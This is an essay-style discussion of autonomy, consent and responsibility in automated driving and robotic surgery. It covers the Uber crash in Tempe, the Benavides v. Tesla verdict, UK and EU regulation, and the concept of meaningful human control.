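Automated driving could greatly improve mobility. Santoni de Sio and Fossa expect disabled and older people to find it easier to reach jobs, schools and doctors, and people generally to have more choice about where to live. Evidence that this has happened is harder to find than evidence that people hope for it. One study they cite, by Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz (2019), examined whether blind people were willing to accept autonomous vehicles, not how much more they would travel. Waymo does provide 400,000 rides a week, but that total does not show how many passengers were unable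 to drive, or would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi.

A better study would record how often disabled and older people left home before and after a service arrived, and compare them with similar people in a city without one. It should also record the journeys they could not make. A taxi driver may guide a blind passenger to the right door or fold a wheelchair into the boot. Removing the driver could exclude people who need that assistance, even though it helps those whose only difficulty is driving. Santoni de Sio and Fossa therefore expect the gains to be widespread only if developers consider these passengers from the start, instead of designing mainly for wealthy, able-bodied customers.

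### Routes, cameras and dependence on a company

*Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) examines the choice of route in detail. A driver can ignore a navigation system by steering another way, but an automated car both chooses the route and follows it, so a passenger who dislikes the route has fewer opportunities to change it.

Automated route planning can serve a passenger's aims better than she could herself. It can account for traffic jams and take her to a hospital in a city she has never visited. If she only cares about arriving quickly, she loses little by leaving the details to the car, much like Prunkl's Sarah, who lets a friend choose her groceries.

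But the passenger may care about things the software does not account for. Fossa's examples include avoiding roads where cameras would collect data about her. The company may also have its own interests, such as taking her past shops that pay for advertising, which would be a form of manipulation if she did not know about it.

Fossa thinks letting users set their own preferences would solve only part of the problem. A woman might tell the car to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, yet want to go straight through it on the way to an emergency room. If she were driving, she could make that exception at once, but fixed settings might not allow for it. Giving everybody detailed control would also make it harder for a city to reduce congestion and energy use by spreading traffic across its roads.

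Fossa assumes that people own their automated cars, and notes that shared fleets need separate discussion. A robotaxi passenger is probably in a weaker position than an owner, because the company can set the same rules for everyone and change them overnight. She can easily refuse a particular ride if she has other ways to travel. If she has sold her car, or never could drive, she depends on the company to keep serving her street at a price she can afford.

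Remote staff can also observe the passenger. Waymo's letter lists checking whether a car is occupied or clean among their simpler tasks. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. Someone who had collapsed would welcome such attention, but a tired passenger may find it intrusive, since sleeping is one of the freedoms a driverless car is supposed to give her.

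### Should manual driving become illegal?

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, it should be illegal for people to drive. Human drivers would then be the moral equivalent of drunk robots. The argument needs roughly three premises:

1. Driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do.
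2. People can travel in driverless cars instead of driving themselves.
3. The law should forbid people to expose others to a serious risk that they could easily avoid.

Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll (2020) give a more cautious answer in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, and each of these premises leaves room for doubt.

Waymo's record supports the first premise in the places where its cars operate. Its 93 percent reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians is especially relevant, because pedestrians are third parties. But Waymo's figures come from surface streets in cities with little snow, so they cannot justify banning human driving on mountain roads in winter. They also compare its cars with the average driver, whereas a ban would apply to the most careful drivers too.

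The second premise is false for most people today. A person in one of the 15 cities may be able to summon a robotaxi, but a person in a remote village cannot. Even where robotaxis operate, a ban would leave people who could not afford them without a car.

The third premise is the most disputable. Current law does not require people to choose the safest car available. They may drive old cars without automatic emergency braking, although a newer model would put pedestrians at less risk. Sparrow and Howard could reply that the difference in risk is much larger between human and machine drivers than between old and new cars, and that the law already forbids drunk driving for the same reason.

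There may also be less restrictive ways to reduce the risk. If emergency braking, speed limiters and alcohol locks halved the human rate of injury crashes, from 3.77 to about 1.9 per million miles, switching to a driverless car with Waymo's rate of 0.67 would prevent 1.2 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.1. A ban would still save lives, but a government would have to justify it by a much smaller benefit.

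Automation also has drawbacks for some people. Santoni de Sio and Fossa note that many enjoy driving as a form of freedom, and that others distrust automated cars or worry about privacy. A ban on human driving would force these people to delegate it, so Prunkl's defence of voluntary delegation would not apply to them. But pedestrians have autonomy too, and they never agreed to let other people's driving endanger them. A serious injury can prevent a person from carrying out far more of their plans than losing the right to drive would.

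The case for a ban is therefore strongest in a crowded city centre with a proven, affordable driverless service, and weakest on empty rural roads. It also matters who decides. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall a complaint that officials asked citizens where a new road should go but not whether they needed one. By the same reasoning, voters should be able to decide whether to give up manual driving, not only which company will drive them.

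### Consent to an operation that a robot partly performs

A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the operation, so he loses none when a robot makes the incision. His autonomy depends mainly on how he learns about the operation beforehand and decides whether to have it.

In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) requires doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The test does not mention robots, but it can apply to them. A patient would reasonably want to know:

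- which steps the robot carries out by itself, and who approves its plan
- whether the surgeon can stop it in time and finish the operation by hand
- how often it has failed or needed correction in patients like him
- how many times this surgeon has used it
- what other treatments are available, including an operation without the robot

The term "robotic surgery" doesn't settle any of these questions, because it covers both robots that copy the surgeon's movements and robots that carry out a plan. Giving an autonomy level would not help much either, since experts disagree about the levels.

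Sometimes the surgeon will not know the answers. Most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed had no clinical test data in their FDA records. If nobody has measured how often surgeons have to take over from a robot, the surgeon should tell the patient that too. The patient might reasonably accept an uncertain risk, but he cannot do so knowingly if the surgeon presents it as small.

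Consent also has to cover what the operation is for. A surgeon marking the outline of a prostate for the AquaBeam may have one patient who wants as much relief from his symptoms as possible, and another who would accept less relief for a lower risk to his sexual function. The surgeon can discuss this with each man and adjust the outline. If a future robot draws up the plan, somebody will still have to ask the patient what he wants and make sure the plan reflects it, because even a technically excellent plan could be designed for an aim he does not share.

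### Whether a patient can insist on a human surgeon

An adult who can make his own decisions may refuse a robotic operation, even for reasons his doctors consider foolish, but he generally cannot make a surgeon perform a different one. In *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England held that a patient cannot demand treatment his doctor does not think clinically appropriate. A hospital could therefore respect his refusal and still decline to operate by hand, as long as it told him about reasonable alternatives elsewhere.

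The value of this refusal depends on whether a surgeon nearby can do the operation well without the robot. If surgeons lose their manual skills, or never acquire them, the manual operation may become more dangerous or disappear. Patients would still have the right to refuse the robot, but refusing could mean having no operation.

A nervous robotaxi passenger can end the ride, but a patient under anaesthetic cannot change his mind partway through, so he has to set his conditions in advance. He should know before the operation that the surgeon may have to abandon the robot and make a large incision, and he should be able to say whether he accepts that.

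Where surgeons are scarce, a robot may give patients a choice they did not have before, as Yang and colleagues hope robotic catheters will do for stroke patients. A patient who could not otherwise be treated in time has little real choice about using the robot. He is still better off than without it, because the robot did not create the shortage and gives him a chance of recovery.

This reasoning fails if the robot contributes to the shortage. A health authority might install one in a rural hospital and then use it to justify closing a specialist unit that patients could previously reach. Some people would get treatment sooner, while others would lose access to a human specialist they preferred. To find out whether patients had gained overall, researchers would need to compare, before and after the change, how many received treatment, how well they recovered and which options they had.

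Consent is also a problem in stroke treatment, because a patient may arrive unable to speak or understand what is happening. Doctors can usually give urgent treatment without his consent if it is in his interests and they do not know of a valid earlier refusal. He cannot weigh up the robot's record or ask for a human instead, so his protection has to come from the people who decided beforehand that the robot was safe enough to use and from the clinicians who supervise it.

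## Who answers for the outcome when control is divided

A person who drives or performs surgery by hand usually has the authority to decide, the practical ability to intervene and the legal responsibility. Automation can divide these among a driver, an employer, a manufacturer and a regulator. Someone who supervises a machine may have the authority to overrule it but too little time or information to do so, and the law may still hold her responsible.

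### How Elaine Herzberg died

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted a Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on a fixed route. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

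| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | Reclassifies her several times, including as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Registers an imminent collision, but suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
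| 0.2 s | Does not brake fully, because braking could no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | | Begins to steer left |
| 0 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It also could not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing that.

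Uber had built in the one-second delay because the software sometimes raised false alarms and the company expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Braking at the system's limit of 0.71 g as soon as the collision seemed imminent would not have prevented it. But if the car was then travelling at 40 to 44 mph and about 22 metres away, this would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph or less. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

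Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. If so, she was doing something for her employer when she looked away from the road.

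About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to record events on a tablet as well as watch for hazards. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

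The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have been due to drug-impaired judgment. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

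Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber as a corporation. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash had been only a matter of time once Uber left her without a second employee. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

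### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. That person then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The rules for a machine can produce this result without anybody intending it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not recover control. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot still cannot cope, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having failed. A Level 3 car that gives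 its driver the required ten seconds to take over could put her in the same position.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have detected the fault, and that the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. By contrast, within days of Herzberg's death the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

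Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she wrote before Vasquez was charged. The case fits her concept only partly. Vasquez had time to prevent the crash, and watching the road was her job, so she wasn't innocently taking the blame for a machine she couldn't control. But Uber made her inattention more likely by leaving her alone and unsupervised, and it removed the emergency braking that might have compensated for it. Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, although several people had made the failure possible. Prosecutors may have found it easier to prove one person's negligence than to attribute a series of engineering and staffing decisions to particular managers.

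### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Civil courts can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault and the driver responsible for most of the fault. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, not to cover the victims' losses, so Tesla could owe $243 million despite its minority share of the fault.

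Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot had misled McGee about its safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The two accounts are partly compatible, since a driver can be reckless partly because he overestimates his car.

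The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla, or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability rewards companies for making safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

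A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. But many drivers become less attentive when a car steers itself, which a manufacturer can foresee and design for. The objection is therefore weaker than it would be if the recklessness had nothing to do with the product. This does not settle whether Tesla did enough in 2019.

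In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict. Whatever the court decides, one jury's division of fault over a 2019 car will not determine how fault is divided in later cases. Criminal law can still treat the driver as solely responsible. NHPR reports that prosecutors charged a California driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people.

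### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself in set conditions, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is on. She cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, answers to the regulator for the car's driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, people injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

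The immunity has limits. If the car asks the user to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again when a transition period ends, whether or not she has responded. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A Level 2 driver gets no immunity, because in law she is still driving. The Act would not have protected Vasquez either, whose car was an unauthorised prototype that she was supposed to watch.

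This matches legal responsibility to practical ability more closely than the law does for a Level 2 driver. How closely depends on the length of the transition period. If a person absorbed in a film needs more time than that to take over, she will become responsible for the car before she is ready to drive it.

The Act also covers decisions made long before a crash. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It is also an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could make drivers think it can drive itself, which addresses the kind of misunderstanding alleged in *Benavides*.

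British drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow small commercial pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns the person supervising the machine. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, a supervisor must be able to:

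- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely too much or automatically on what the system produces
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Awareness of automation bias may do little good, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. A company would achieve more by making the machine's errors easier to see or by giving the supervisor more time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows the company to build such oversight measures into the product, but it does not decide who pays if oversight fails.

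The article applies differently to surgery and driving. It covers AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment, which would include many surgical robots. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for these devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. A robot that only follows fixed rules may fall outside the Act because it may not count as AI.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-safety laws. The European Commission must still take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way, which would mean that Article 14 no longer applied directly to surgical robots either.

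### Why surgeons and hospitals still carry most of the liability

If a robotic operation goes wrong, the patient usually has a clearer claim against the surgeon and the hospital than against the manufacturer. The surgeon recommended the operation, approved the plan and could stop the robot. Most surgical robots only copy the surgeon's movements, so a bad cut is more likely to look like her mistake. The hospital generally answers for its employees' negligence, and must also maintain the robot and check that surgeons are competent to use it.

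A claim against the manufacturer typically requires proof that the product was defective or that its warnings were inadequate. In the US case *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the team had to finish without it. The patient sued the manufacturer and lost because he had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries.

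Manufacturers can still be liable. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, not only the surgeon who used it, about its dangers. A revised EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove a defect.

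These rules suit a robot that copies the surgeon's movements better than one that works from its own plan. Discussions of responsibility often blur this difference. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed 66 publications and identified responsibility and control as one of seven main themes. They had trouble sorting the publications by level of autonomy because many described the technology vaguely.

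*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test of the surgeon's responsibility when a robot acts by itself. She may be responsible for harm if she supervised badly and careful supervision might have prevented it. If she can show that she did everything her role required, responsibility may pass to someone else. This is fairer than blaming her for everything the robot does, but it depends on hospitals and manufacturers defining a supervisory role that a person can perform.

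A surgeon may also worry about what happens if she overrules the robot:

| | The patient recovers | The patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows the robot's plan** | Nobody questions the decision | She can point to the plan in her defence |
| **She overrides it** | Nobody can be sure that the override helped | She has to explain why she departed from the plan |

The surgeon therefore has an incentive to follow the plan even when she doubts it. The law does not formally reward this, because courts judge her by what a reasonable surgeon would have done, and a reasonable surgeon would not follow a plan that was obviously wrong. But if a robot built up an excellent record, a lawyer could argue that overriding it was unreasonable. This is mostly a prediction, since few robots in clinical use make decisions a surgeon could override.

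If the prediction is right, surgeons would keep their authority to overrule the robot but become reluctant to use it. Ficuciello and colleagues worry that surgeons may trust a robot over their own better judgment, and fear of liability would add to the pressure to defer. Hospitals could reduce that pressure by recording the reasons for each override when it happens and reviewing decisions to follow the robot as closely as decisions to overrule it.

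### What makes human control meaningful

British and EU law both give people a role in supervising machines, but a person can have such a role without controlling much. The idea of "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, is meant to separate real control from control in name only. Ficuciello and colleagues quote a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, which argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control of the weapon.

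The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands its abilities and effects and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

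Neither condition requires anyone to have their hands on the controls. A car that always brakes for pedestrians tracks an important human reason even if its passenger is asleep. Uber's test car failed the tracking condition in Tempe. Everyone involved had reason to want it to brake for Herzberg, but its software could not anticipate where she was going.

A Level 2 car tracks its driver's reasons while it keeps its lane and its distance from moving traffic. But if it cannot recognise a stopped vehicle at high speed, as in the BlueCruise crashes, the car and driver together respond to the danger only if the driver is watching. The tracing condition is harder to satisfy through the driver, because she may not know about this limit. The engineers who set the limit understand it, so the car's failure to brake can be traced to them. The law may still hold the driver mainly responsible.

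Tracking in automated suturing depends on the surgeon's reasons as well as the neatness of the stitches. She wants a join that heals, so she has reason to avoid unhealthy tissue and to change the plan if the patient starts bleeding. If the robot responds only to the shape and movement of the tissue, she has to act on these other reasons herself. A robot such as STAR allows this by letting her choose the plan and correct a stitch. Ficuciello and colleagues add that soft tissue needs closer supervision than bone.

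Tracing requires the surgeon to understand why the robot proposes one plan over another and to have enough time to compare them. The robot's reasons may be hard to understand if it has learned its methods from data. Tracing also creates a problem for microsurgery, the repair of very small structures such as blood vessels. One reason to automate microsurgery is to let less experienced surgeons offer it, but they may be unable to supervise the robot properly if only an expert can tell when it is making a mistake.

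Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that doctors might sometimes have to give up meaningful control, for example if a robot could stop the bleeding from a burst blood vessel before a person could approve its plan. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, doctors could keep meaningful control even if nobody could intervene in time. The robot could satisfy both conditions for such control if doctors had decided in advance when it should act, understood its limits and accepted responsibility for using it.

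### Can anyone measure it?

A common objection is that these conditions are too vague to test. They do not specify whose reasons count when a driver wants to speed and a pedestrian wants her to slow down, or how much a supervisor has to understand. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether anyone had meaningful control of the same car.

Defenders can reply that parts of it are measurable. George and colleagues measured tracking by comparing the driver's steering force with the car's and asking drivers whether the car understood their intentions. To measure tracing, a hospital could test surgeons on a robot's known weaknesses before letting them supervise it, then insert simulated failures to see how many they catch and how quickly. Such tests need care because people learn to satisfy whatever a test measures, as drivers did when they nudged the wheel to silence a warning.

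Courts also apply standards that nobody can measure precisely, such as reasonable care. This answers the objection better for a judge, who can examine one crash in detail, than for an engineer, who needs to know before a car goes on sale whether it will pass. The engineer can still use the two conditions to find designs that clearly fail, even without a precise scale. For example, if a car relies on its driver to brake for stopped vehicles but the manual never mentions this, the driver has not been given control of that risk.
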